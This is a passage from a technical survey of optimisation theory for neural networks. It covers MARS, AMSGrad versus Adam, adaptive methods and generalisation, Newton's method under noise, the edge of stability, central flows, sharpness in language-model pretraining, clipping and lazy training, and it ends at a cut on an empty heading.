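A well-chosen coefficient keeps the correction from raising the variance, but the reduction is small when the gradients are weakly correlated. If the gradients have equal variances and correlation ρ, the best coefficient is ρ, and the variance ratio becomes 1 − ρ². When ρ is 0.3, the full correction raises the variance by 40%, while a coefficient of 0.3 lowers it by 9%.

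Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MARS*, brought variance reduction to language models. Their method has no snapshots. It evaluates the current mini-batch ξₜ at both the current and the previous parameters, and replaces the gradient with

cₜ = ∇f(wₜ; ξₜ) + γ · β₁/(1 − β₁) · [∇f(wₜ; ξₜ) − ∇f(wₜ₋₁; ξₜ)].

The bracket estimates how much the gradient changed in one step, with little noise because both gradients use the same examples. It brings the old gradients in the momentum average up to date. The number γ sets the strength of this correction, and with γ = 0, cₜ is the ordinary gradient. MARS shortens cₜ if its length exceeds 1, then passes it to AdamW, to a simplified Shampoo, or to Lion, an optimiser that steps by the sign of its momentum.

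Yuan and colleagues argue that variance reduction suits language models because training them now rarely involves data augmentation, batch normalisation or dropout. This is only part of the explanation, since Defazio and Bottou had worked around much of the trouble these techniques cause and still found no gain. Comparing parameters one step apart, instead of up to an epoch apart, also avoids relying on an outdated snapshot.

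In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, MARS consistently beat AdamW on GPT-2 models with up to 770 million parameters. *MARS-M* (2025) combines MARS with a version of Muon and reports steady gains over that version alone. It is less clear that variance reduction explains these gains. To save computation, the default version, MARS-approx, reuses the gradient stored from the previous step instead of computing two gradients per step. The stored gradient came from a different mini-batch, so the noise in the two gradients no longer cancels.

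Apart from the clipping, the momentum in MARS-approx works out to

(1 − γ) × (the ordinary momentum average) + γ × (the newest gradient).

MARS-approx gives the newest gradient more weight than usual, which makes the average noisier. Yuan and colleagues found that the exact version was only marginally better, so most of the gain over AdamW must come from something other than variance reduction. They also show that the momentum rules of Lion and Muon have the same form as MARS-approx. The success of MARS is therefore weak evidence that the convex theory of variance reduction applies to networks.

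### AMSGrad and the problem that Adam gets wrong

Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, found a one-parameter convex problem on which Adam converges to the worst possible point. The parameter x ranges from −1 to 1, and the mini-batch losses cycle through Cx, −x and −x, with C greater than 2. For C = 3 the average loss is x/3, so the best value is x = −1.

The example uses Adam without momentum (β₁ = 0) and with β₂ = 1/(1 + C²), which is 0.1 here. Once the running average v of squared gradients has settled into its own cycle, x moves as follows:

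| Gradient | v | Adam moves x by | SGD moves x by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.21 | −1.05α | −3α |
| −1 | 1.72 | +0.76α | +α |
| −1 | 1.07 | +0.97α | +α |
| Whole cycle | | +0.68α | −α |

The large gradient points the right way, but it also raises v, so Adam divides it by almost its own size. By the time the small gradients arrive, the large one's contribution to v has mostly decayed, and Adam shrinks them very little. Adam therefore drifts to x = +1, while SGD goes to −1.

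A β₂ of 0.1 is far below the values people use, but Adam can also fail with more realistic settings. Reddi and colleagues ran it with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99 on a problem whose gradient is 1010 once every 101 steps and −10 otherwise, and Adam again ended at +1. They proved that for every fixed pair of settings with β₁ < √β₂, there is a problem on which Adam fails in this way.

Kingma and Ba wrongly assumed in their convergence proof that α/√v never increases. AMSGrad makes this true by dividing by the square root of the largest v so far. In the three-step example, it divides every gradient by √8.21, or about 2.9, so x moves by 0.35α per cycle towards −1. Reddi and colleagues published a proof that AMSGrad converges on convex problems. Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, found a mistake in that proof and gave a new one.

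Reddi and colleagues found that AMSGrad did better than Adam on logistic regression and a small convolutional network. The advantage did not hold up in a larger comparison, *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (Robin Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig, 2020), which tested 15 optimisers on eight problems. The results below are means and standard deviations over ten runs, after 75 tuning runs for each optimiser and problem, with a constant learning rate.

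| Problem | Measure | Adam | AMSGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy quadratic | loss | 86.58 ± 1.95 | 87.64 ± 1.00 |
| MNIST, autoencoder | loss | 27.77 ± 0.03 | 27.85 ± 0.07 |
| Fashion-MNIST, autoencoder | loss | 23.06 ± 0.10 | 23.11 ± 0.10 |
| Fashion-MNIST, classifier | accuracy (%) | 91.69 ± 0.16 | 92.26 ± 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | accuracy (%) | 82.95 ± 0.70 | 83.42 ± 0.65 |
| CIFAR-100 | accuracy (%) | 54.84 ± 0.65 | 52.34 ± 1.03 |
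| SVHN (house numbers) | accuracy (%) | 94.84 ± 0.30 | 95.58 ± 0.31 |
| *War and Peace*, next character | accuracy (%) | 61.97 ± 0.12 | 61.52 ± 0.13 |

AMSGrad does better on three of the eight problems and Adam on five, including the quadratic. When the learning rate warms up and then decays, AMSGrad's lead on SVHN falls from 0.74 points to 0.20. So although AMSGrad fixes Adam's total failure on one convex problem, it makes little consistent difference on these eight.

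Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, give the best explanation of why Adam works in practice despite Reddi and colleagues' counterexample. Reddi and colleagues fix Adam's settings and then construct a problem on which those settings fail, whereas practitioners choose settings for a problem they already have. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a fixed problem, Adam converges if β₂ is above a threshold and β₁ is below √β₂, although noise may keep it in a region around a critical point. The threshold is higher for smaller batches. Their theorem does not assume convexity, so the difference between the counterexample and practice comes from the order in which the problem and settings are chosen, not from the shape of the loss.

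In classifiers trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 2,500 combinations of β₁ and β₂, almost every β₁ gave a low error when β₂ was large. Some combinations in which both were small gave an error about 1.4 times larger. The practical lesson is to raise β₂ when training with small batches, which does not require AMSGrad.

*On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) extends the counterexample to every choice of β₁ and β₂, and to AdamW and Muon. It uses gradients of 2 + δ, −1 and −1, where δ has to be small enough for the chosen settings. A calculation with the paper's formulas shows that, with Adam's defaults of β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the drift goes the wrong way only if δ is below about 0.00005. The average losses at the two ends then differ by less than 0.00004, so the wrong end is almost as good as the right one. With C = 3, default Adam moves in the right direction.

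GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 all trained successfully with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, values that the original theorem covers. Heilman and Mohanty note that Adam still appears to be more widely used than AMSGrad. AMSGrad's guarantee also does not extend to non-convex losses in general, since *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) gives a simple non-convex case in which AMSGrad converges to a local maximum.

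### Adaptive methods and the choice of minimum

Optimisers can be ranked by the trained model's accuracy on new data as well as by speed. If a model has more parameters than training examples, many parameter settings can have zero training loss, and two optimisers can find different ones. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) constructs a convex problem on which SGD's solution is perfectly accurate on new data and Adam's is almost useless.

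The task is to predict a label y of +1 or −1 with a linear model and squared loss. Positive examples are slightly more common. Each example has these features:

- one feature equal to the label itself;
- two features that are always 1;
- features that are 1 for this example and 0 for all others: one of them if the label is +1, and five if it is −1.

Only the first feature is useful for new data. A model can use the unique features to memorise the training set, but they never appear again.

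When SGD starts at zero, it only adds multiples of the training examples to the weights, so it ends at the zero-loss solution with the smallest Euclidean norm. With six positive and four negative examples, that solution gives the label feature a weight of 0.76 and each constant feature a weight of 0.09. A new positive example scores 0.93 and a new negative one −0.58, so SGD classifies both correctly.

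Adam and the related methods AdaGrad and RMSProp scale each parameter's step by the size of its past gradients, so their first step changes every weight with a non-zero gradient by the same amount. In this dataset, the resulting weights fit all the training labels equally well. The next gradient therefore has the same pattern of signs, and the weights stay equal in size throughout training, ending at +¼ or −¼. The label feature and the two constant features all get +¼, so a new example scores (y + 2)/4, which is ¾ for a positive example and ¼ for a negative one. Both scores are positive, so the model classifies every new example as positive and is wrong almost half the time if the two labels are almost equally common.

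Wilson and colleagues found a similar pattern on four networks: an image classifier for CIFAR-10, a character-level model of *War and Peace*, and two sentence parsers. SGD, with or without momentum, did better on held-out data than the adaptive methods, even when the adaptive methods had equal or lower training loss. At that point the network results agreed with the convex example, and Wilson and colleagues advised practitioners to reconsider using Adam.

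Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) replied in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* that Adam includes SGD with momentum as a special case. Adam divides by √v + ε, and if ε is much larger than √v, the divisor is nearly constant and the adaptive scaling almost disappears. For example, when gradients are small, Adam with ε = 1 and α = 1 behaves like SGD with momentum 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, apart from Adam's bias correction early in training. Adam therefore cannot do worse than SGD with momentum if all its settings are tuned well enough.

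An optimiser that includes another as a special case can, by construction, do at least as well when both are fully tuned, but good settings might have been too hard to find in practice. Choi and colleagues tested this on networks and found that the more general optimiser did no worse. Wilson and colleagues had tuned only the initial step size and its decay, leaving ε at its default, which ruled out the settings that make Adam behave like SGD. With those settings, Adam would also find nearly the same solution as SGD in the convex example.

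Tuning all four of Adam's settings takes more runs than tuning one. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) argues that comparisons should include the computation used for this search. The results of Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig show that the amount of tuning matters. They tuned Adam's step size, β₁ and β₂ but not ε, and with this ordinary level of tuning Adam did better on some networks and worse on others. On CIFAR-100, Nesterov's method reached 57.9% accuracy against Adam's 54.8%, but on the MNIST autoencoder, the average loss was about 36 for both Nesterov's method and SGD, against 28 for Adam.

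Wilson and colleagues' example also depends on fitting the training set perfectly through features that occur only once. Language models, unlike some image classifiers, do not come close to a perfect fit. They are also trained on most of their text only once, so a lower training loss usually means a lower loss on new text. It therefore hardly matters for language models which zero-loss solution an optimiser reaches.

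### Newton's method and 1/k step sizes

Newton's method, which divides the gradient by the curvature, reaches the minimum of a quadratic in one step. On other smooth, strongly convex losses, once the method is close enough to the minimum, each step roughly squares the error, for example from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.0001. This guarantee requires accurate gradients, and no method that uses only gradients has one as fast for this class.

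Noise removes most of this advantage even on a parabola. Take a loss ½hx² and a gradient estimate hx + e, where e is random noise of typical size s. A full Newton step moves x to

x − (hx + e)/h = −e/h.

The new position does not depend on the starting point, so the step helps a lot if x was far away. But x is now at a typical distance of s/h from the minimum, and each further full step only moves it to another random point at the same typical distance, which brings no improvement.

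The textbook remedy is to make the step size at step k proportional to 1/k. After k Newton steps of sizes 1, 1/2, ..., 1/k, x equals minus the average of the k noise terms, divided by h. It is typically s/(h√k) from the minimum, and the average excess loss is s²/(2hk). Cutting the excess loss tenfold therefore takes ten times as many steps. SGD with well-chosen 1/k steps has the same rate on strongly convex losses, so in this phase knowing the curvature can improve the constant but not the rate.

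A weakness of the 1/k rule is that the right multiple of 1/k depends on the curvature. If SGD uses steps of c/k, the distance to the minimum along a direction of curvature h shrinks roughly like k^(−ch), apart from noise. This is fast enough when ch = 1, but when ch = 0.1, a million steps reduce the distance only about fourfold, and halving it again takes about a billion steps in total. A network has many curvatures, most of them unknown, and training usually stays for a long time in the gradient-dominated phase, where large steps are safe and useful.

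Reddi and colleagues had the same difficulty with a milder rule. Their theorems require a step size proportional to 1/√t, where t is the step number. They used this step size for logistic regression but a constant one for all their networks, and they remark that decay as rapid as 1/√t usually performs poorly in practice.

Newton's method has another problem that does come from non-convexity. In the two-weight network with loss ½(ab − 1)², gradient descent starting from a = b = 0.1 moves towards the minimum at a = b = 1. The curvature along the diagonal a = b is negative at the starting point, so dividing the gradient by it reverses the direction of the step. Newton's method moves both weights to about −0.002 and then almost exactly to zero, converging extremely fast to a point that has loss ½ and is not a minimum.

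A practical version therefore needs a substitute for the matrix of second derivatives that has no negative curvatures and fits in memory. The full matrix for the smallest GPT-2, with 125 million parameters, has about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ entries. Shampoo and a related method, K-FAC, use much smaller approximations that have no negative curvatures. They lose Newton's very fast convergence near a minimum, but they can still speed up progress along flat directions, mostly while the gradient is large compared with the noise. This fits the finding of Dang, Wen and Malladi that curvature-based methods improve relative to other methods as batches grow.

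### How typical these cases are

These four cases cannot show how often rankings change, because people remember them for being surprising. The paper by Reddi and colleagues won a best paper award at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. A paper in which the same optimiser wins on both logistic regression and a network attracts much less attention, though it is also evidence of how often rankings change.

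There is also a bias in the other direction. Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig listed more than a hundred optimisers for deep learning, most of them tested only in the paper that introduced them. Inventors have an obvious reason to report that their optimiser wins on every problem they tried. An unbiased estimate would require someone to choose the optimisers and problems in advance and tune every optimiser in the same way.

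Several methods from convex theory succeeded on networks. In the comparison by Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig, Nesterov's method had the best accuracy of all 15 optimisers on CIFAR-100, both with and without a warmup-and-decay schedule. Shampoo and the more recent Schedule-Free method both came from analyses of convex losses.

AdaGrad, which Duchi and colleagues published in 2011, has had the most influence. It divides each gradient entry by the square root of the sum of all its past squares, and its convex guarantee can be much better than SGD's when most gradient entries are zero. On deep networks the growing sum makes the steps shrink too quickly, so RMSProp and Adam replaced it with an average that gives older gradients progressively less weight. Adam kept AdaGrad's scaling, which came from convex theory, but dropped the full sum on which AdaGrad's convex guarantee relied.

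## How curvature and features change while a network trains

In linear and logistic regression, the weights multiply features that stay the same throughout training. With squared loss, the curvature is then the same at every point, so every optimiser faces the same steep and flat directions. In a deep network, each layer computes the features for the next one. Training changes these features, and the curvature changes with them. The curvature an optimiser encounters therefore depends partly on the optimiser and its step size, an effect that a convex benchmark with fixed features cannot show.

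### Sharpness in the two-weight network

Curvature depends on the weights even in the two-weight network with loss ½(ab − 1)². The curvature in the direction of b is a², so changing a changes the curvature for b. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, has b² and a² on its diagonal and 2ab − 1 in both off-diagonal entries. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along two perpendicular directions, and the larger one is the sharpness.

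At a minimum, where ab = 1, the eigenvalues are a² + b² and 0. The second eigenvalue is 0 because the minima form a curve along which the loss does not change.

| Minimum (a, b) | Sharpness | Largest stable step size |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| (2, 0.5) | 4.25 | 0.47 |
| (10, 0.1) | about 100 | 0.02 |

All three minima give the same function, which returns its input unchanged. But gradient descent with a step size of 0.5 can settle only at minima with sharpness below 4.

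Suppose gradient descent starts at (2, 0.51), close to the minimum at (2, 0.5), with a step size of 0.5. On a quadratic with curvature 4.25, the error would grow by a factor of 1.125 at every step. On this loss, the product ab jumps back and forth across 1, a little further each time, for about 25 steps, and the loss rises from 0.0002 to about 0.02. Then the swings shrink, and the parameters settle near (1.86, 0.54), where the sharpness is about 3.76.

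Each step multiplies a² − b² by exactly 1 − α²(ab − 1)², so a moderate error ab − 1, whether positive or negative, brings a² and b² closer together. The sharpness at a minimum equals √((a² − b²)² + 4), so oscillations in the error move the parameters towards flatter minima until the step size is stable. This correction has limits, and from (a, b) = (10, 0.1001) the error grows about 49-fold per step and gradient descent diverges.

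### The edge of stability

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured sharpness while training networks with exact gradients, which rules out sampling noise. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, trained to classify 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. With squared error and a step size of 2/600, the sharpness rose for nearly all of training but never reached 600, where gradient descent becomes unstable. They call this rise progressive sharpening. It also occurs in the two-weight network. As the weights move from (0.1, 0.1) to (1, 1) in small steps, the sharpness first dips from 0.99 to 0.5 and then rises to 2.

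At a step size of 0.01, the limit on sharpness is 200. Once the sharpness reached 200, the parameters began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, further each time, as a quadratic model predicts. About 215 steps later, the swings were large enough to make the loss jump. On a quadratic they would have kept growing, but in the network the sharpness stayed at or just above 200, and the loss went up and down from step to step but fell over longer stretches. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability.

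They found the same behaviour in eleven small networks, in deep linear networks, in a transformer trained on Wikipedia text and in three standard image classifiers. With momentum β, the sharpness rose to (2 + 2β)/α, which replaces 2/α as the limit. With cross-entropy, the sharpness usually drops again at the end of training, because confident predictions have little curvature, as in logistic regression. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) includes a three-layer network trained with a step size of 0.5, whose sharpness levels off near 4, the same limit as in the two-weight example.

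One experiment shows that the step size was limiting the sharpness. Cohen and colleagues trained a network at a step size of 2/200 until the sharpness levelled off, then cut the step size to 2/300. The sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped only at the new limit.

A small enough step size avoids instability but makes training very slow. In a VGG image classifier with batch normalisation, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 along the path that gradient descent takes in the limit of tiny steps, so a step size that is stable throughout has to be below 0.0009. Training would then take at least 16,622 steps, compared with 329 at a step size of 0.16. A step size of 0.16 is stable only up to a sharpness of 12.5, so the fast run trains in a much flatter region than the slow one.

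A common textbook rule sets the step size to 1 divided by the current sharpness. Cohen and colleagues found that this rule did much worse than fixing the step size at 1 divided by the initial sharpness. The textbook rule lowers the loss at every step, but its steps shrink as the network sharpens. The fixed step size often raises the loss for a step or two but lowers it more overall. The descent lemma cannot explain this, because it guarantees progress only while the sharpness along the path is below 2/α, where α is the step size.

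### Why the loss keeps falling

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, explain the edge of stability with one more term of the Taylor expansion than the usual theory includes, an idea they credit to earlier work by Damian and others. Suppose the parameters swing around a point w̄ along the sharpest direction u, and are currently a distance x away from w̄. The gradient there is approximately

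∇f(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇f(w̄) + xS·u + ½x²∇S,

where S is the sharpness at w̄ and ∇S is its gradient. The middle term produces the swings, and it changes sign whenever x does, so it cancels out over time. The last term depends on x² and never changes sign. Each gradient step therefore also takes a small step towards lower sharpness, and larger swings make that step larger. In the two-weight network, the factor 1 − α²(ab − 1)² does the same job.

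The result is a cycle. When the sharpness exceeds 2/α, the swings grow, and growing swings reduce the sharpness until it is below 2/α. Then the swings shrink and the sharpness starts to rise again. With several sharp directions at the limit at once, the details become chaotic, but Cohen, Damian and colleagues found that the average path is still predictable. For one such direction, it follows

dw/dt = −α[∇f(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)],

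which they call a central flow. Here σ² is the average squared size of the swings. It does not have to be fitted to data, because only one value keeps the sharpness at exactly 2/α:

σ² = −2(∇S·∇f)/‖∇S‖².

The loss along this averaged path never rises. The measured loss is higher by about σ²/α on average, because the actual parameters are on the walls of a valley while the averaged path runs near its floor. The measured loss curve can therefore be bumpy even when the averaged path is making steady progress.

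The central flow predicted the path of the weights, the size of the swings and the smoothed loss curve with good numerical accuracy on six small architectures: a convolutional network, a ResNet, a vision transformer, an LSTM, a transformer and Mamba, a recent sequence model. It was less accurate at large step sizes, after large loss spikes and with cross-entropy loss. Its derivation is informal, covers only exact gradients and assumes progressive sharpening without explaining it. But few theories of deep learning predict whole training runs this closely, and this one does not use convexity.

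### How adaptive optimisers handle curvature

Adam divides each gradient entry by √v, so its stability depends on the Hessian rescaled in the same way. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, call the largest eigenvalue of this rescaled Hessian the preconditioned sharpness. With v held fixed, Adam is unstable on a quadratic when the preconditioned sharpness exceeds (2 + 2β₁)/((1 − β₁)α), which is 38/α for the usual β₁ = 0.9. In full-batch training of a fully connected network, a convolutional network and two wide residual networks, the preconditioned sharpness levelled off at 38/α. For the seven other adaptive methods they tested on the fully connected network, including AdamW, AMSGrad and AdaGrad, it levelled off at or just above each method's own limit.

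In the 2022 experiments, the ordinary sharpness usually kept rising after the preconditioned sharpness had levelled off. Plain gradient descent cannot stay in regions with a sharpness above 2/α, but Adam can enter sharper regions because v grows there and shortens its steps. When Cohen and colleagues froze v, the ordinary sharpness mostly stopped rising. They also cite an earlier comparison in which a VGG network trained with an adaptive optimiser ended up 40 times sharper than one trained with SGD.

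The curvature measured at a checkpoint depends on the optimiser that produced the checkpoint. A network trained from the start with a different optimiser might never have come near that region of the loss surface. This makes it harder to predict how optimisers will rank from their results on a quadratic, even one fitted to a real network.

The central-flow analysis also gives a reason why RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, works well. In a simplified version with a single step size α/√v for all parameters, the edge of stability is where αS/√v = 2. Rearranging gives

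α/√v = 2/S.

On average, the optimiser therefore takes the largest step that is stable at the current sharpness, without computing the sharpness. α now affects step size only indirectly, by controlling how strongly the swings push the parameters towards flatter regions, where the steps are longer.

Cohen and colleagues tested how much the push towards flatter regions matters by simulating a version of the optimiser without it, using the same rule for setting step sizes. This version was faster at first, because none of its movement went into reducing sharpness. Later it reached sharper regions, had to take smaller steps and fell behind. The researchers found the same pattern for full RMSProp, and called it "acceleration via regularization".

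A quadratic has the same curvature everywhere, so a quadratic benchmark cannot show the advantage of finding flatter regions. A short test on a network could also fail to show it, or even rank the two versions in the wrong order.

Full RMSProp has a separate step size for each parameter. Once v has adjusted to the current weights, these step sizes solve an optimisation problem that involves the Hessian, although RMSProp computes only gradients. When α is large, the solution is roughly the set of step sizes that has the largest harmonic mean while keeping training stable. At smaller α, a second term in the problem becomes important and slows progress. So RMSProp adapts to curvature, as many practitioners had assumed, but it does this through its oscillations.

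### Language models in 2026

Most of these experiments used small networks and exact gradients, while language-model training uses mini-batches and changing learning rates. Measuring sharpness in a large model also takes a lot of compute. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) replaces sharpness with a quantity that takes about five or six evaluations of the loss to compute. It is 2 divided by the smallest step size at which the optimiser's next update would raise the loss. This quantity measures curvature along the direction of that update and is usually lower than the sharpness.

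In checkpoints of the language model OLMo-2 7B, this measure fell early in training, then rose through the rest of the 4-trillion-token pretraining run and the later stage on 50 billion more tokens. The learning rate was falling for most of that time, which raises the stability limit, so a rise is expected if the curvature follows the limit, but it does not show that the model was at the limit. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports a similar rise in five language models using a different measure, the change in a model's predictions when random noise is added to its weights.

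In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss of every mini-batch with its local quadratic approximation and ran the optimiser on that instead. If the run stays bounded at the actual learning rate but diverges at a slightly higher one, such as 1.2 times the actual rate, training is at the edge of stability. They tested over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 runs, with models of 43 million to 787 million parameters.

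Most checkpoints were at the edge, but there were exceptions. With small batches, the approximation stayed bounded at every learning rate tested after the early phase of training. The edge appeared at a larger batch size on datasets where large batches are useful, such as the web text in FineWeb. Training also left the edge after a large enough cut in the learning rate. Although training at the edge is normal, learning rates far beyond it do harm. At a peak learning rate of 0.04, the actual rate was about ten times the stable one, and the final loss was worse.

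Before running this test, Cai and colleagues had to remove a second source of instability, negative curvature. The Hessian always had some, though after warmup its magnitude was less than a tenth of the sharpness. On a quadratic, even slight negative curvature eventually causes divergence at every learning rate, but it did not do so in the actual runs.

These results suggest that a local quadratic describes language-model training best with small batches and after the learning rate has decayed, and worst during the long stretch of large-batch training at a constant high learning rate. It can still predict where instability begins in that stretch, but it wrongly predicts that training will then diverge.

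Mini-batches also change which measure of curvature settles at 2/α. In plain SGD, the sharpness of the full loss often does not, but Andreyev and Beneventano found that a related quantity does. It measures the curvature of each mini-batch's loss along that mini-batch's own gradient. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) builds on this result and finds that, with momentum, the level at which the quantity settles depends on both β and the batch size. More momentum raises that level in one batch-size regime and lowers it in the other.

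Muon has no established stability limit yet. In *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026) found that on CIFAR-10 it trains stably above the limit that applies to Adam and RMSProp. *The Road Taken* (2026) compares several optimisers and finds that some exceed the standard limit by a large margin, which varies by optimiser. It suggests that the limit should use the curvature along the actual update rather than along the sharpest direction. If so, a network's sharpness alone is not enough to tell which optimiser can take larger steps on it.

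### Curvature that grows with the gradient

Since no finite L covers a whole network, theorists have looked for weaker assumptions that still lead to useful theorems. *Why gradient clipping accelerates training* (2019) introduced the most influential of these:

‖∇²f(w)‖ ≤ L₀ + L₁‖∇f(w)‖.

The left side is the size of the largest curvature, positive or negative, and the bound allows it to grow with the gradient. The idea came from measurements on real networks, where smoothness varied widely during training and tended to be worse when the gradient was large.

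The function x⁴ satisfies the condition with L₀ = 12 and L₁ = 3, although its curvature has no upper limit. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 converges from x = 1, but from x = 10 the gradient is 4,000 and the first step lands at −390. Later steps grow without limit. With a fixed step size, gradient descent converges from x = 10 only if the step size is below 0.005, which makes it unnecessarily slow near the minimum.

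Gradient clipping solves this problem by shortening any gradient that exceeds a chosen maximum length to that maximum. With a maximum of 1 and the same step size of 0.1, x moves by 0.1 per step for about 94 steps. After that, the gradient is shorter than 1, so clipping no longer changes it and the updates are the same as in ordinary gradient descent.

The general argument is similar. Under the condition, an unclipped step lowers the loss by about α‖∇f‖², but the curvature can cost up to

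½α²(L₀ + L₁‖∇f‖)‖∇f‖².

This contains the cube of the gradient's length, so for a large gradient the cost exceeds the gain unless α is tiny. If clipping reduces the gradient to length 1, the guaranteed decrease is about

α(1 − αL₁/2)‖∇f‖ − ½α²L₀,

provided that the curvature does not change much within the step. A step size below 2/L₁ then makes progress however large the gradient is, as long as the gradient is not too small compared with L₀. The 2019 paper proves that clipped gradient descent can be arbitrarily faster than gradient descent with a fixed step size under this condition.

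Clipping has an advantage on x⁴, which is convex, so the advantage does not depend on non-convexity. A convex benchmark can show it if the curvature varies enough and the starting point is far enough from the minimum, so least squares cannot show it because its curvature is constant.

*Is numerical optimization theory irrelevant to machine learning practice in 2026?* includes a variant of the curvature bound that uses the remaining loss f − f* instead of ‖∇f‖. This bound allows the most curvature at the start of training, which is an argument for warmup (starting with small steps and increasing them). *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) gives evidence for this. In the runs it examines, language models start in a sharp region and move to a flatter one, and a high learning rate without enough warmup often makes training unstable early on.

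Neither condition holds everywhere on the two-weight loss. At the minimum (10, 0.1), the gradient and the remaining loss are zero while the sharpness is about 100. Minima further along the curve are even sharper, so no choice of L₀ and L₁ can cover all of them. The conditions can hold in the region an optimiser passes through, but then the constants depend on the optimiser too. The conditions also do not explain progressive sharpening, in which the curvature rises while the loss falls.

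### Wide networks that behave like linear models

There is one setting in which the features hardly change and most of these complications disappear. Take a version of the two-weight network with m hidden units and output

F = (a₁b₁ + … + aₘbₘ)/√m.

All the weights start at 1 or −1, with signs chosen so that F = 0, and training with small steps brings F to the target of 1. Let K be the squared length of the gradient of F with respect to the weights. The error F − 1 shrinks at a rate proportional to K, and K equals the sharpness at a minimum of the loss. K starts at 2 and ends at √(4 + 4/m).

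| Hidden units | K before training | K after training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.45 |
| 100 | 2 | 2.01 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 2.0001 |

With 10,000 units, each weight moves by only about 0.005, because the change in the output F is spread over so many weights. The gradient of F with respect to the weights stays almost the same, so F is almost linear in the weights over that range. Training is then nearly a linear regression whose fixed features are the gradients of F at the start, and its loss is nearly convex.

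With more than one training example, K becomes a matrix, the neural tangent kernel. Its entry for examples i and j is the dot product of the gradients of the network's outputs on those examples. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) calls training lazy if the model behaves like its linear approximation around the starting weights. It also shows that almost any model whose output starts near zero, whatever its width, becomes lazy when its output is multiplied by a large enough constant, because much smaller changes in the weights are then enough to fit the data.

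In the lazy regime, a convex benchmark could be an excellent guide to how optimisers compare on the network. Optimisers would rank almost exactly the same on a linear regression on the network's initial gradients as on the network itself, as long as each one keeps the network in that regime.

### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition in networks

A fast convergence rate requires less than lazy training. It is enough to have the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, ‖∇f‖² ≥ 2μ(f − f*), along the optimiser's path, if the step size is also small enough for the curvature there. In the two-weight network,

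‖∇f‖² = 2(a² + b²)f,

so the condition holds with constant μ wherever a² + b² is at least μ. It fails at the origin.

Yet the loss is not convex even in a small region around a minimum, because the straight line between two nearby points on the curve ab = 1 leaves the curve. This happens whenever a model has more parameters than it needs and its minima form a curved set. *Fit without fear* (2021) concludes that "convexity, even locally, cannot be the basis of analysis" for such models. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition can still hold when the minima form a curved set.

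Suppose a network has tangent kernel K and its loss f is half the sum of squared errors. If r is the list of errors, then ‖∇f‖² = rᵀKr, which is at least 2f times the smallest eigenvalue of K. The condition therefore holds with μ equal to that eigenvalue wherever it stays positive, even if K changes somewhat during training. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, showed that wide networks satisfy a version of the condition, which explains why gradient descent can fit their training data perfectly.

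The result explains why training succeeds, but it is less useful for choosing an optimiser. It guarantees a convergence rate for gradient descent but gives no estimate of how much faster Adam or Muon would be.

### How far real networks are from the lazy regime

In a lazy network the Hessian barely changes, so progressive sharpening is a sign that a network is not lazy. The VGG network's sharpness rose about 350-fold along the path of tiny steps. In the 2021 experiments, Cohen and colleagues also found that networks sharpen less when they are wider or shallower or the task is easier. These findings agree with the theory, but an ordinary image classifier is clearly far from the limit the theory describes.

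For large language models, the evidence is less direct. Kalra and colleagues found that the curvature of a seven-billion-parameter model was still changing late in pretraining, and Cai and colleagues found smaller models at the edge of stability at most checkpoints. Size alone evidently does not make these models lazy. Whether a model is lazy depends on its width, the initial scale of its weights and outputs, the difficulty of the task and the length of training.

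The kernel argument for the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition also fails in this setting. OLMo-2 7B trained on about 4 trillion tokens, or 570 per parameter. A kernel with one row per predicted token would have rank at most seven billion, the number of parameters, so its smallest eigenvalue would be zero and the argument would give no positive μ. The condition might still hold for another reason, as it does in ordinary least squares with more examples than parameters, but the theorem for wide networks does not establish it.

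## Whether non-convexity explains Adam's lead over SGD

Adam's lead over SGD is much larger on language models than on most image classifiers, and researchers have studied it more closely than almost any other gap between two optimisers. It is therefore a good test of the idea that convex benchmarks mislead because networks are not convex. Adam also beats gradient descent by a wide margin on some convex problems, including some linear models and a quadratic with nine parameters, where its lead should disappear if non-convexity were the cause.

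### The gap without noise

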